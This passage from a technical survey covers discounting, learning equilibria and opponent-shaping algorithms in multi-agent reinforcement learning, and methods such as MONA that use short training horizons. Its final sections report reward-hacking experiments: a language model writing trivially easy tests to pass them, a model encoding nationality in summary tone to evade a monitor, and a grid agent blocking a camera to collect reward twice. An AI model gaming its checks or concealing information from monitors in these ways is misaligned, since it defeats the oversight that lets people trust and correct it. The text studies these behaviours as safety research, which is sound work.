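| Down | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down always gives the row player 1 more than Up. If both players use algorithms that learn best replies, the row player settles on Down and the column player on Left, which is the only equilibrium of the stage game and gives them payoffs of 2 and 1. Suppose instead that the row player's designer deploys an agent that plays Up in every round. The column player learns that Right gives it 2 and Left gives it nothing, so it switches to Right, and the row player gets 3.

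The original algorithms converged to an equilibrium, but the row player's designer still had a reason to replace that player's algorithm. Shoham and colleagues conclude that learning can't be separated from teaching when several agents learn at once. In the donation game, similarly, two learners that settle on mutual defection get 0 each. If a designer replaces one of them with tit-for-tat, the replacement can get 2 per round, as long as the other agent remembers the last round, has a γ above 1/3 and explores enough to discover that cooperation earns more.

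A learning equilibrium rules out such replacements. Let V₁(σ₁, σ₂) be designer 1's payoff when the designers deploy the learning algorithms σ₁ and σ₂. The pair is a learning equilibrium if

V₁(σ′₁, σ₂) ≤ V₁(σ₁, σ₂)

for every other algorithm σ′₁ that designer 1 could deploy, and the same holds for designer 2. In the game above, two best-reply learners fail this test.

In *Efficient learning equilibrium*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004) add two requirements about time. The algorithms must reach a target payoff in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, and a deviation must become unprofitable within polynomial time. They prove that such equilibria exist in repeated games where players see every move, whether the target is a Nash equilibrium payoff or the highest total payoff for the group. If players can't see every move, an efficient learning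 equilibrium may not exist, although Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) showed in an earlier version that one does when the players' interests coincide.

As with the folk theorem, a game can have many learning equilibria, and some are bad for everyone. A policy that never changes still counts as a learning algorithm, so two agents that always defect in the donation game are in a learning equilibrium. Clifton and Riché therefore propose that designers agree in advance on a welfare function, such as the sum of their payoffs, and deploy algorithms that maximise it and punish any agent that does not.

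### What a long-run average leaves out

Clifton and Riché define a designer's payoff in the learning game as the long-run average reward, so rewards lost during learning don't affect the payoff if learning ends. If two agents in the donation game average 0 for 1,000 rounds while they learn and then cooperate forever, their long-run average reward is 2, but their discounted average at γ = 0.99 per round is about 0.0001.

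The average also affects which algorithms are in equilibrium. In *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier draft of the same work, Clifton and Riché assume that each agent can verify whether the other followed the agreed algorithm. Their algorithms divide time into blocks. If the partner complied throughout the last block, the agent spends some of the next block estimating the policies that maximise welfare and the rest playing its own policy among them. If the partner deviated, the agent spends the next block learning and playing a punishment policy. Under several further assumptions, Clifton and Riché prove that these algorithms form a learning equilibrium and converge to policies that are at least locally optimal for welfare.

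One assumption is that the share of rounds spent on estimation shrinks to 0. Every block includes some estimation, so the average block length must grow without limit. This does no harm under average reward, because a deviator gains for only one block at a time and then loses for another. With discounting, however, the earlier gain can outweigh the later loss. In the donation game, defecting from the start of a block of L rounds is like defecting against a grim trigger player that reacts L rounds late. Defecting is then worth at least 3(1 − γᴸ), which exceeds the 2 from cooperating once L reaches 110 at γ = 0.99, or 1,099 at γ = 0.999. Since blocks eventually exceed any such length, the algorithms are not a learning equilibrium in this game for designers with any constant γ below 1.

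### Learning tit-for-tat

An agent usually sees only what its partner does, not the algorithm behind it. Clifton and Riché's learning tit-for-tat (L-TFT) therefore tests whether the partner's moves look like those of a cooperative learner. The agent trains one policy to maximise the sum of both players' rewards and another to minimise the partner's reward. After each episode of 20 rounds, it compares two explanations of the partner's recent moves. One is that the partner is learning to maximise the same sum, and the other puts no limit on what the partner is learning. If the cooperative explanation fits clearly worse, the agent punishes the partner for one episode.

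Clifton and Riché tested L-TFT in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player receives −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, while a lone defector receives 0 and a lone cooperator −3. They also built an exploiter that runs the same test on its own moves and acts selfishly whenever it predicts that it will pass. After long training, both kinds of partner cooperated with L-TFT, and payoffs in the final ten episodes were within 0.03 of −1.

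The results over the first 4,000 rounds were less favourable. When L-TFT used a tolerant test, an exploiter that knew the test's setting averaged −0.98 and L-TFT averaged −1.41. Two tolerant L-TFT agents averaged −1.11 each, so a designer facing one of them could gain about 0.13 by deploying the exploiter. A stricter test held the same exploiter to −1.81, but two L-TFT agents with strict tests averaged only −1.28 and −1.20 with each other, probably because they sometimes punished cooperative play by mistake. In the equilibrium of this 4,000-round learning game, the second designer deploys an exploiter 12% of the time. The standard errors are as large as 0.1, so the exact mixture is unreliable, but the results clearly show that an algorithm that resists exploitation in the long run can still be exploited over a shorter period that matters to its designer.

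### How patient a steering agent must be

Opponent shaping means choosing one's play or policy updates to steer what another agent learns. The row player that teaches its partner by playing Up is a simple case. Suppose that the column player keeps playing Left for ten policy updates and then switches to Right for good. Compared with playing Down forever, steering costs the row player 1 per update for ten updates and then gains it 1 per update forever. With a discount factor of γ per update, the net gain is

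γ¹⁰ − (1 − γ¹⁰) = 2γ¹⁰ − 1

so steering pays only if γ exceeds 0.933. The required patience rises with the length of the costly phase.

| Updates before the partner switches | Minimum γ per update | Effective horizon at that γ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.933 | 15 |
| 100 | 0.9931 | 145 |
| 1,000 | 0.9993 | 1,443 |

Under average reward, which ignores any finite cost, steering pays however long the partner takes to switch.

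Steering can also hurt the partner. The column player prefers Right as long as the row player chooses Up more than a third of the time, so the row player can choose Up at random just over a third of the time and average nearly 3.67. The column player then gets about 0.67, less than the 1 it got before the row player began to steer.

### LOLA: looking one update ahead

A naive learner uses the plain policy gradient, which treats the other player's policy as fixed. Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, imagines that the opponent makes one naive update and evaluates the payoff after it. Let x₁ and x₂ be the players' policy parameters, f₁ and f₂ their expected returns, and α the size of the opponent's update. Player 1 then climbs the gradient of

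f₁(x₁, x₂ + α∇₂f₂(x₁, x₂))

where ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to x₂. Because player 2's update depends on x₁, this gradient includes the effect of player 1's policy on what player 2 learns next.

In the Up–Down game, let u be the probability that the row player chooses Up and r the probability that the column player chooses Right. The row player's expected payoff is 2 + 2r − u, so a naive learner always lowers u. The column player's payoff changes by 3u − 1 for each unit of r, so a naive column player changes r by α(3u − 1) at each update. After one such update, the row player's payoff is

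2 + 2r + 2α(3u − 1) − u

which changes by 6α − 1 for each unit of u. A LOLA learner therefore raises u only if α is greater than 1/6. If the column player learns more slowly than that, a single update moves it too little to repay the cost of steering, even though the change in its behaviour would last.

LOLA makes no difference in a single round of the donation game. Cooperating lowers the partner's payoff by 1 whatever the player does, so the player's policy doesn't affect the partner's update. In the repeated game, the partner's gradient depends on how the player responds to past moves. According to Cooijmans and colleagues, LOLA was the first general learning algorithm to find tit-for-tat there, whereas naive learners converge to permanent defection unless they start close to tit-for-tat.

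LOLA assumes that its opponent is a naive learner and that its own policy will stay fixed during the opponent's update. Both assumptions are false when two LOLA learners play each other. In Cooijmans and colleagues' experiments with Chicken, two LOLA learners averaged −1.64, compared with −0.05 for two naive learners.

### Meta-value learning: a discounted sum over updates

Cooijmans and colleagues remove both false assumptions and look further ahead. In the Bellman equation for their meta-value, given earlier as V(x) = f(x) + γV(x′), the players' next policies are

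x′ = x + α∇V(x)

where each player's part of ∇V(x) is the gradient of that player's own meta-value. Everyone's next update follows the meta-value itself, so the forecast agrees with how the players really learn. This also makes the Bellman equation circular, because V depends on updates that depend on V. Cooijmans and colleagues handle this by training a neural network to predict V and adjusting it to shrink the difference between the two sides of the equation. If the opponent learns in some other way, the learner uses the opponent's observed updates instead.

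The longer view changes the result in the Up–Down game. Suppose the row player permanently raises u by a small amount against a naive column player. It pays the cost at every update, but r also rises a little further at every update. As long as r stays between 0 and 1, the change has a positive discounted value if

γ > 1/(1 + 6α)

With α = 0.01, this requires γ above 0.943, and with α = 0.1 a γ of 0.63 is enough. A LOLA learner would not steer in either case. Cooijmans and colleagues acknowledge that a discount factor over updates is hard to interpret, because its meaning changes with the learning rate. Under the formula, halving the size of each update makes an agent with the same γ more short-sighted.

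The first test of meta-value learning used a game where each player's policy is a single number. The game has two stable outcomes, and both players prefer the same one. Naive learners went to whichever outcome was nearer, and LOLA reached the better outcome from only slightly more starting points than they did. With γ above 0.9, meta-value learners reached the better outcome from every starting point surveyed.

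In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they compared several learners whose policies depend on the last round. Each player gets −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. M-FOS (Model-Free Opponent Shaping), which Lu and colleagues published in 2022, also looks many updates ahead. It learns a rule that chooses its whole next policy instead of making small changes to the current one, so its behaviour can change abruptly.

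| Learner | Its return against a naive learner | The naive learner's return | Its return against its own kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | −1.99 | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA | −1.36 | −1.38 | −1.04 |
| M-FOS | −0.56 | −2.02 | −1.01 |
| Meta-value | −0.55 | −2.00 | −1.05 |

Each of the three shaping methods cooperates when it plays against itself. Against a naive learner, LOLA improves both players' returns by about the same amount, while M-FOS and meta-value learning improve only their own. Cooijmans and colleagues observed that the meta-value learner quickly adopted an extortion policy, which makes cooperation the other player's best reply but gives the extortioner most of the benefit. It then adjusted this policy as the naive learner changed, until the naive learner earned no more than it would have from mutual defection.

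These agents used two discount factors, 0.96 per round within the repeated game and 0.95 per policy update. During training, however, Cooijmans and colleagues varied the second at random between 0 and 1, favouring values near the two ends. When they fixed it at 0.95 instead, the agents ended in mutual defection. An agent that acts on a per-update discount of 0.95 may therefore cooperate or defect depending on which other values it was trained on, so the result can't be attributed to patience alone.

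### FURTHER: the average after everyone has settled

Kim, Riemer and colleagues (2022), in *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, replace the discounted sum with average reward. They describe each agent by its current policy and an update function, which gives the probability of each possible next policy based on the current one and the agent's latest experience. As the agents keep learning, their policies settle or enter a repeating cycle. Each agent's objective is its average reward over this final pattern, so the policies the agents pass through on the way don't affect it.

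Agents are in an active equilibrium if none of them can increase its average reward by changing its policy or its update function. This is close to a learning equilibrium with long-run average payoffs. Special cases of active equilibrium include an ordinary Nash equilibrium of fixed policies and a cycle in which the policies keep changing. An agent that maximises the objective by itself need not end in any equilibrium, because it may do better by exploiting a flaw in how the others learn.

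Kim and colleagues built an algorithm called FURTHER for this objective. Since the agent can't see the others' policies, it infers those policies from the others' moves and predicts how they will change. The main comparison is with LILI, an earlier method by Xie and colleagues that also predicts how others will learn but maximises a discounted return. Kim and colleagues implemented LILI by changing only the target for the value estimates in FURTHER, so the comparison isolates the effect of the objective. A third method, MASAC, also maximises a discounted return but ignores the others' learning.

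In one experiment, the agent plays Bach or Stravinsky against a Q-learner. Both players want to make the same choice, but the agent prefers B, while the Q-learner prefers S and begins with estimates that favour it. Over 20 runs, an agent using FURTHER consistently kept choosing B, receiving 0 until the Q-learner switched to B and 2 per round after that. An agent using LILI often settled for S. In a coordination game where both players used the same algorithm, FURTHER consistently reached the better of two equilibria, while the other methods sometimes reached the worse one.

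FURTHER also did better in larger games. In a simulated contest where two four-legged robots try to push each other out of a ring, it won 60.6% of its matches against LILI and 63.9% against MASAC. A version for large groups beat the corresponding version of LILI in a battle between two teams of 25 agents.

### Whether a discounted objective is short-sighted

Kim and colleagues call discounted objectives myopic because their horizon is only about 1/(1 − γ) steps. They use the word for any limited horizon, not just for ignoring the future altogether. The table on steering supports part of this criticism. For any fixed γ below 1, steering a slow enough learner isn't worthwhile, and a designer may not know beforehand how slowly the agent's partner will learn. But if the partner's learning time has a known limit, some γ below 1 is high enough to make steering worthwhile.

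The Bach or Stravinsky experiment is weaker evidence against discounting than it first appears. LILI used γ = 0.99 in the main comparison. If agreeing on S is worth 1 to the agent, as in the usual version of the game, then at this γ it should accept 0 for up to 68 rounds to get 2 per round afterwards. Kim and colleagues also varied γ and found that LILI fell short at every value, but its value estimates became unstable and had large errors as γ approached 1. LILI may have failed at low γ because it gave later payoffs too little weight, but its failures at high γ seem to come at least partly from the difficulty of learning values over long horizons. Average reward avoids that difficulty, which is a good reason to use it in an algorithm even if the designer discounts future payoffs.

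The opposite complaint applies to average reward. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their objective has no preference among update functions that eventually reach the best outcome, even if some are very slow. As a partial remedy, FURTHER estimates values by the differential return, which adds up how far each reward falls above or below the long-run average ρ:

(r₀ − ρ) + (r₁ − ρ) + (r₂ − ρ) + …

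The differential return is the bias from the discussion of Blackwell optimality. In the Up–Down game, ρ is 3 for a row player that always plays Up. If the partner switches after ten updates, the row player gets 1 instead of 3 ten times, so the differential return is −20. If the partner takes 1,000 updates, it is −2,000. The differential return therefore favours the faster of two routes to the same average. It doesn't limit how much payoff an agent should give up for a higher average, so a route that reaches 3.01 after a million updates still ranks above one that reaches 3 after ten.

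FURTHER also depends on assumptions about how the other agents learn. Its objective is simplest if the final pattern doesn't depend on where the agents start. To ensure this, Kim and colleagues assume that small random changes can eventually move each agent from any policy to any other, and that this noise fades over time. They show how the starting point can matter using a Q-learner in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If the Q-learner never explores, some of its initial estimates leave the other player with no way to get more than −2, the payoff from mutual defection, but if it explores enough, the other player's best achievable average payoff is the same wherever the agents start.

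An agent that plays grim trigger and never changes its policy violates this assumption, because nothing the other player does can restore cooperation. Even when the assumption holds, escaping a bad pattern can take a very long time. As shown in the section on learning dynamics, the rate at which noisy learners leave mutual defection can fall exponentially with batch size. Average reward counts an escape in full even if it takes longer than any training run.

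FURTHER also treats the agent's own policy as fixed when it predicts the others' learning, although the agent keeps changing that policy during training. Kim and colleagues explain that also planning over the agent's own future learning would be computationally intractable. Meta-value learning includes the agent's own updates, but it requires access to the other players' parameters, and Cooijmans and colleagues tested it only with policies described by at most five numbers.

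### Learned update rules and lifetime return

A third option is to count payoffs over a fixed lifetime. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses such an objective to learn the update rule itself. The method, DUOS, trains a neural network that outputs a change to the agent's policy. After each match, the network takes as input the agent's own payoffs and both players' moves, but never the other player's parameters, policy or payoffs. The agent starts each lifetime with a random policy, so whatever it learns comes from the update rule.

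A training lifetime has 100 updates. The objective is the average of the agent's mean payoffs over its first 10, 25, 50 and 100 updates, each including the payoff of the initial policy. The initial policy and the first ten updates therefore carry 44% of the total weight, and the last 50 updates carry 12%. Unlike in constant discounting, the weights are tied to fixed times, as in Hutter's approach, and payoffs after the 100th update have no weight. Suppose steering lowers the agent's payoff by 1 per update at first and then raises it by 1 per update. Under these weights, steering is worthwhile if the initial loss lasts up to 14 updates. With a constant discount factor γ, a loss of that length would be worthwhile only if γ were above 0.951.

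Lee and colleagues trained DUOS against copies of itself, naive learners, agents that nearly always cooperate or nearly always defect, and opponents trained to exploit it. They then ran tournaments with lifetimes of 50 matches of 20 rounds each, in which every round counted equally. In the prisoner's dilemma, DUOS gradually led a naive learner to cooperate in 92.9% of rounds while cooperating in only 16.4% itself. When the researchers replayed these lifetimes with DUOS using its final policy from the first match, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. The result therefore depended on DUOS changing its policy over the lifetime, and evaluating only the final policy would not have shown this.

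DUOS had the highest average score across five games, after the researchers rescaled each game's scores so that the worst entrant got 0 and the best got 1.

| Method | Average over five games | Prisoner's dilemma | Coin Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| SHAPER | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| M-FOS | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Naive | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

Agents were ranked by total payoff, so DUOS came first in the prisoner's dilemma even though it earned less than its opponent in six of its eight pairings. It often did well by settling on outcomes that were also good for its opponent. In Chicken, DUOS did not give way to M-FOS or to SHAPER, another learned shaping method, which acts on its own history of play. Neither of them gave way either, and the resulting collisions lowered DUOS's score.

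Two copies of DUOS cooperated in 93.4% of rounds in the prisoner's dilemma, and in 99.8% towards the end of a lifetime. But when DUOS trained against a copy of itself, Lee and colleagues credited each copy with the average of both payoffs. With that credit, even an agent that ignores the future does better by cooperating, because cooperating raises the pair's total payoff. These results are therefore not evidence that self-interest over a lifetime is enough to produce cooperation.

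The tournaments leave out Advantage Alignment, a 2025 method by Duque and colleagues. According to Lee and colleagues, it shapes opponents through estimates of their values, whereas LOLA differentiates through their updates. It needs information about the opponent at every policy update. Lee and colleagues excluded it because their version failed their check against the original results, so the ranking does not show how the two methods compare.

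Lee and colleagues list groups of interacting language models among the settings where agents' interests partly conflict. Methods that read an opponent's parameters would be hard to use there, because a language model has billions of parameters and Cooijmans and colleagues describe feeding one neural network's parameters into another as a major challenge. DUOS does not need to read an opponent's parameters, but in the matrix games its rule produces a separate change for each of only five situations. The Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid, has too many situations for this, so Lee and colleagues used a rule that could only keep, shrink or reverse an ordinary policy-gradient update. After training, the rule left the update almost unchanged, so DUOS learned much like a naive learner and did not shape its opponents.

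## Training with a discount factor other than the designer's own

The discount factor used in training need not match the weight that the designer gives the future. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes the guidance discount factor, which the agent uses to choose its policy, from the evaluation discount factor, which the designer uses to judge that policy. Designers can set the two apart for strategic reasons, as when an impatient designer sends a patient agent to bargain. More often, they lower the training γ to make learning easier, and some researchers now propose lowering it to make agents safer.

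### Less noise and less overfitting

Distant rewards add noise to an agent's estimates. Suppose an agent plays the donation game against tit-for-tat, and each payoff it observes contains an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. If it cooperates once where it would have defected, it loses 1 now and gains 3 in the next round, so its discounted total changes by 3γ − 1. The errors from all the rounds add noise to that total with a standard deviation of 1/√(1 − γ²).

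| Training γ | Effect of cooperating once | Noise in the discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | +1.97 | 7.1 |
| 0.9 | +1.70 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | +0.50 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | −0.10 | 1.0 |

Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 removes two-thirds of the noise but little of the effect, so the agent needs only about a seventh as many samples to learn that cooperating gives it a higher payoff. Lowering γ to 0.3 removes hardly any more noise than lowering it to 0.5, and it reverses the sign of the effect.

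Jiang and colleagues study another benefit of a low γ. Their agent estimates from limited data how its actions change its situation, then plans as if the estimate were exact. Long-range plans can rely on errors in the estimate, much as a complicated curve can fit the noise in a small sample. A low γ limits this overfitting by narrowing the set of policies the planner can choose. For given rewards, that set contains only the policies that would be best in at least one possible environment. At γ = 0 it contains one policy, which takes the highest immediate reward in every situation (assuming no ties). The set never shrinks as γ rises. With ten situations and two actions, it contains at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies once γ is close enough to 1.

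They tested this on random environments of that size, with an evaluation discount factor of 0.99. With little data, the agent did best in the true environment at an intermediate γ. The best γ rose as the number of samples for each situation and action increased from 2 to 20.

Their bound on the designer's loss has one term for each side of this trade-off. Let γₑ be the evaluation discount factor, R the largest possible reward, n the number of samples for each situation and action, and N the number of situations times the number of actions times the number of policies counted above. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

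R(γₑ − γ)/((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) + (2R/(1 − γ)²) × √(ln(2N/δ)/(2n))

The first term is the loss from planning with the wrong discount factor, and it vanishes when γ equals γₑ. The second is the loss from the inaccurate estimate, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data. The bound explains why an intermediate γ is best, but it is too loose for choosing a value. At γₑ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the first term alone is 90R, while the maximum possible return is 100R.

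Later work specifies more precisely when a lower γ helps. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) shows that for several methods that learn values from experience, lowering γ is equivalent to adding an explicit penalty to the learner's objective. How much a lower γ helps depends on the amount of data and how the agent collected it. *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that agents learning from a fixed dataset need a lower γ when the dataset is small or covers the relevant situations poorly.

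Lefebvre and Durand (2024), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, relate the loss from planning over a short horizon to the agent's influence on what happens next. Their bound uses the action variation, which measures how much changing an action can shift the probabilities of the next situation, on a scale from 0 to 2. If it is 0, as for a recommender system whose suggestions don't affect later users, a myopic agent loses nothing. In the donation game, it is 0 against a partner that ignores the player's moves and 2 against tit-for-tat. A short horizon can therefore hurt the player only if the partner reacts to the player's moves.

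They also argue that the case for short horizons is stronger when the agent can't observe its full situation. In a repeated game, a player usually can't observe its partner's strategy, so a designer who followed this advice might shorten the horizon in the setting where the partner's reactions matter most.

### Adjusting γ during training

Designers can also change γ as the agent learns. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, mention an older practice of starting with γ = 0 and raising it once the agent has had some success. Their own method adjusts γ automatically:

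1. Update the policy on one batch of experience, using the current γ.
2. Measure how well the updated policy does on another batch, using a fixed reference value γ′.
3. Shift γ in the direction that would have improved this result.

On 57 Atari video games, with scores scaled so that 100% is human performance, the median score was 144% with a fixed γ of 0.99. Adjusting γ with a reference value γ′ of 0.99 raised the median to 233%. But a fixed γ of 0.995 gave 212%, and adjusting γ with γ′ set to 0.995 gave 268%. The designer must still choose γ′, and that choice affects the result.

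When γ changes during training, the agent's value estimates may reflect an earlier γ, so Xu and colleagues gave the network the current γ as an input. Without that input, the median score at a reference value of 0.995 fell to 183%, below the score with a fixed γ.

Wang, Ye and Liu (2019), in *Beyond Exponentially Discounted Sum*, observe that many ways of adding up rewards lead to the same best policy but differ in how fast an agent learns it. In a maze, for example, any weighting that favours the path to the exit leads to the best policy. The paper therefore trains a neural network to read a whole episode and assign a separate weight to each reward. The agent updates its policy using these weights, and the designer's original return is used to judge whether the update was an improvement. Agents learned faster this way in a maze and several Atari games.

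### When a lower γ removes cooperation

In the donation game, the best policy can depend on how future rounds are weighted. Suppose two designers value all rounds equally but train their agents at γ = 0.3 to reduce noise. Cooperation requires a γ of at least 1/3, so no equilibrium of the training game includes any cooperation. If both agents learn to defect, each designer gets 0 per round, whereas mutual cooperation would give each 2. More data won't help, because defecting is already the correct solution at γ = 0.3.

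Counting policies as Jiang and colleagues do shows which ones a low γ excludes. Suppose the agent distinguishes two situations, depending on whether its partner is about to cooperate or defect. It then has four deterministic policies. When γ is below 1/4, only unconditional defection can be best, however the partner reacts. Between 1/4 and 1/3, the only addition is a policy that cooperates with a partner about to defect and defects against one about to cooperate. Policies that cooperate with a cooperative partner can be best only when γ is at least 1/3. In a single-agent problem, a low γ may exclude mainly policies that fit errors in the data, but here a γ below 1/3 excludes every policy that could sustain mutual cooperation.

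Testing a trained agent with the designer's own γ may not reveal the mistake. If the partner has learned to defect unconditionally, defecting is the best reply at every γ, so the agent's measured loss against that partner is 0. The loss of 2 per round appears only when the two agents are compared with a pair trained at a higher γ.

Raising γ later may not fix the problem either, because agents that learn to defect early can keep defecting after γ passes 1/3. Starting at γ = 0 is therefore risky when several agents learn together.

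Meta-gradients help only if the partner already reacts. Suppose an agent cooperates with probability p in every round. Against tit-for-tat, its discounted value is

3(1 − γ) + (3γ − 1)p

At γ = 0.3, training lowers p. But a higher p is better when evaluated at γ′ = 0.99, and raising γ improves the updates to p, so the method raises γ above 1/3. Against an unconditional defector, the agent's value is −p for every γ, so changing γ does not affect the update and the method does not raise it.

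Few designers would choose γ = 0.3, but more usual values can have the same effect. Suppose the designer cares equally about every round that takes place, and the game continues after each round with probability 0.35. Cooperation is then just possible. Training at γ = 0.95 reduces the effective discount factor to 0.95 × 0.35 = 0.3325, which is below the threshold for cooperation.

The same thing happens if each round consists of many smaller steps and the training program discounts at every step. At γ = 0.99 per step, a round of 110 steps has a discount factor of 0.99¹¹⁰, or about 0.331, so cooperation is impossible even though most engineers would call the agent far-sighted. A designer therefore needs to calculate the discount between rounds, including any chance that the game ends, before comparing it with the threshold.

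A lower γ can also make cooperation easier to keep, since very patient Q-learners abandon grim trigger. At an exploration rate of 0.01, reducing γ from 0.999 to 0.9 makes grim trigger stable and keeps win-stay, lose-shift stable. It also reduces noise. In games, designers can safely lower the training γ only within a range that preserves the equilibria they want.

### Rewards at the end of an episode

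Training programs for language models often give a reward only at the end of an episode, which is one complete attempt at a task. For example, a program may check whether finished code passes its tests. The effect of discounting then depends on whether all episodes have the same length.

Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, consider agents that receive 1 at the end of an episode if they achieved a goal and 0 otherwise. If every episode lasts exactly H steps, the expected discounted reward is

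γᴴ × the probability of success

The factor γᴴ is the same for every policy, so discounting changes neither the ranking of policies nor the exact equilibria. It does shrink the differences between policies, to about 37% of their undiscounted size when γ = 0.99 and H = 100. Suppose a researcher accepts a result as an approximate equilibrium if no agent can gain more than 0.05 in discounted reward by deviating. An agent could then still raise its probability of success by nearly 0.14.

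The same reasoning applies if an agent plays 100 rounds of the donation game and receives its total payoff at the end. Even at γ = 0.3, the best policy is the one with the highest total. Against tit-for-tat, that means cooperating for 99 rounds and defecting in the last, for a total of 201. But in the first round, discounting would multiply this total by about 10⁻⁵², making it too small to learn from. Delaying the payoff also doesn't restore cooperation between two players who reason backwards from a known last round.

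If episodes can end early, discounting favours policies that finish sooner. Suppose a careful policy succeeds 90% of the time after 100 steps, and a hasty one succeeds 60% of the time after 20 steps. At γ = 0.99, the careful policy has an expected discounted return of 0.33 and the hasty one 0.49, so training favours the policy that fails more often. If failure carries a penalty instead of a reward of 0, discounting also favours failing later, because delay reduces the discounted penalty.

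Adalat and colleagues bound the distortion. If no episode lasts longer than H steps, the discounted reward lies between γᴴ times the probability of success and that probability itself. To keep the gap below a chosen error ξ for every policy, it is enough to have

γ ≥ (1 − ξ)^(1/H)

With ξ = 0.05, this gives a discount factor of about 0.9995 for H = 100 and about 0.99995 for H = 1,000. A policy whose probability of success is more than ξ higher than another's then still ranks higher under discounting, but smaller differences may be reversed. At γ = 0.99 and H = 100, the bound permits reversals of differences of up to 0.63.

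Setting γ = 1 avoids the distortion, and the total payoff stays finite because every episode ends. Adalat and colleagues used both 0.99 and 1 in experiments with small multi-agent games rather than language models. Discounting may still be useful if the designer wants speed, since computation costs money. However, the designer can express that preference more clearly with an explicit penalty for each step, because the size of the penalty doesn't depend on whether the agent succeeds.

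### Short horizons chosen for safety

Some designers might want an agent to ignore the future, even though they care about it themselves, because they worry about reward hacking. An agent hacks its reward when it gets a high reward by doing something its designer would not want. An agent that can plan over more steps has more ways to prepare such a hack.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval as a remedy. Training uses γ = 0, so the agent gets no credit for rewards that arrive after later actions. To keep it useful, an overseer estimates how much each action will help in the future and adds that estimate to the immediate reward. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

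immediate reward + the overseer's approval

In MONA, the overseer can consider an action's long-term effects, but must judge the action before seeing its results. An action that sets up a later hack therefore earns no extra reward unless the overseer thinks the action is a good idea. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action, and MONA does not prevent hacks that need only one step.

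In the donation game, an overseer's approval can make a myopic agent cooperate. Cooperating lowers the agent's immediate payoff by 1, so any approval above 1 for cooperating is enough. An overseer that expects a tit-for-tat partner to return 3 in the next round, and values that round as much as the present one, would give cooperation an approval of 3. If the overseer wrongly thinks that the partner cooperates unconditionally, it gives no approval and the agent defects. Whether the agent cooperates therefore depends on how well the overseer predicts the partner, including what the partner will learn.

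Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the first, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. It received one reward for writing valid and correct tests and another for passing them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but too simple, which made the second reward easy to earn. It scored highly on its own tests but badly on tests the researchers had kept back. The model trained with MONA earned a lower training reward but scored higher on the tests kept back.

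In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application, then used only the summary to accept or reject it. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more harshly for some nationalities. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, the model's performance fell sharply. MONA-trained models did about as well as is possible without using nationality, and the same change did not affect them.

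Both of these settings have only two steps. The third is a longer task on a small grid, where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An agent with a long enough horizon learned to block the camera with one box and collect the reward twice. A fully myopic agent with accurate approval pushed in one box as intended. With noisy approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to complete the task, but some horizons were still long enough for the task and too short for the hack.

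One possible compromise here is for the agent to count rewards for a fixed number of steps and rely on approval after that. Unlike a discount factor between 0 and 1, a fixed limit can give full weight to rewards just before it and gives no weight to rewards beyond it. But even with a short limit, an agent can prepare hacks that fit within it.

The protection also disappears if approval depends on an action's actual results. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision a frozen copy of the model made after reading the summary. The model being trained learned to influence the frozen copy through the tone of its summary, and the decisions again depended on nationality. At the extreme, an overseer that waits for the final reward and passes it back as approval recreates ordinary training, even though γ is still formally 0.

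A MONA agent performs worse when the best plan is one that the overseer can't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which AlphaGo played in a game of Go and which baffled expert players but proved to be brilliant. An overseer would not have approved of the move in advance, so a MONA agent would have been unlikely to learn it. In Go, where the rules define winning exactly, this would weaken the agent without making it safer. When the reward might be wrong, however, the overseer can't easily tell a brilliant plan from a harmful one. The researchers advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, because monitoring could still catch most reward hacking and the possible harm was limited.

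### Outer loops that reward later effects

Setting γ = 0 doesn't guarantee that the whole training process is myopic. Training often has an outer loop that compares several learners or settings and keeps those that score best. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) show in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that such a loop can reward effects that the agent's own learning rule ignores.

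Their test is a donation game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating costs 1/2 now and raises the next round's reward by 1. The rewards, after subtracting a constant 1/2, are:

| Previous move | Cooperate now | Defect now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0 | 1/2 |
| Defect | −1 | −1/2 |

Cooperating is worthwhile only if the discount factor γ is above 1/2, so an agent with γ = 0 should defect. The researchers count cooperation as a failure because it means the agent is investing in its own future when its designer intended it not to. An ordinary policy-gradient learner with γ = 0 passed the test by defecting.

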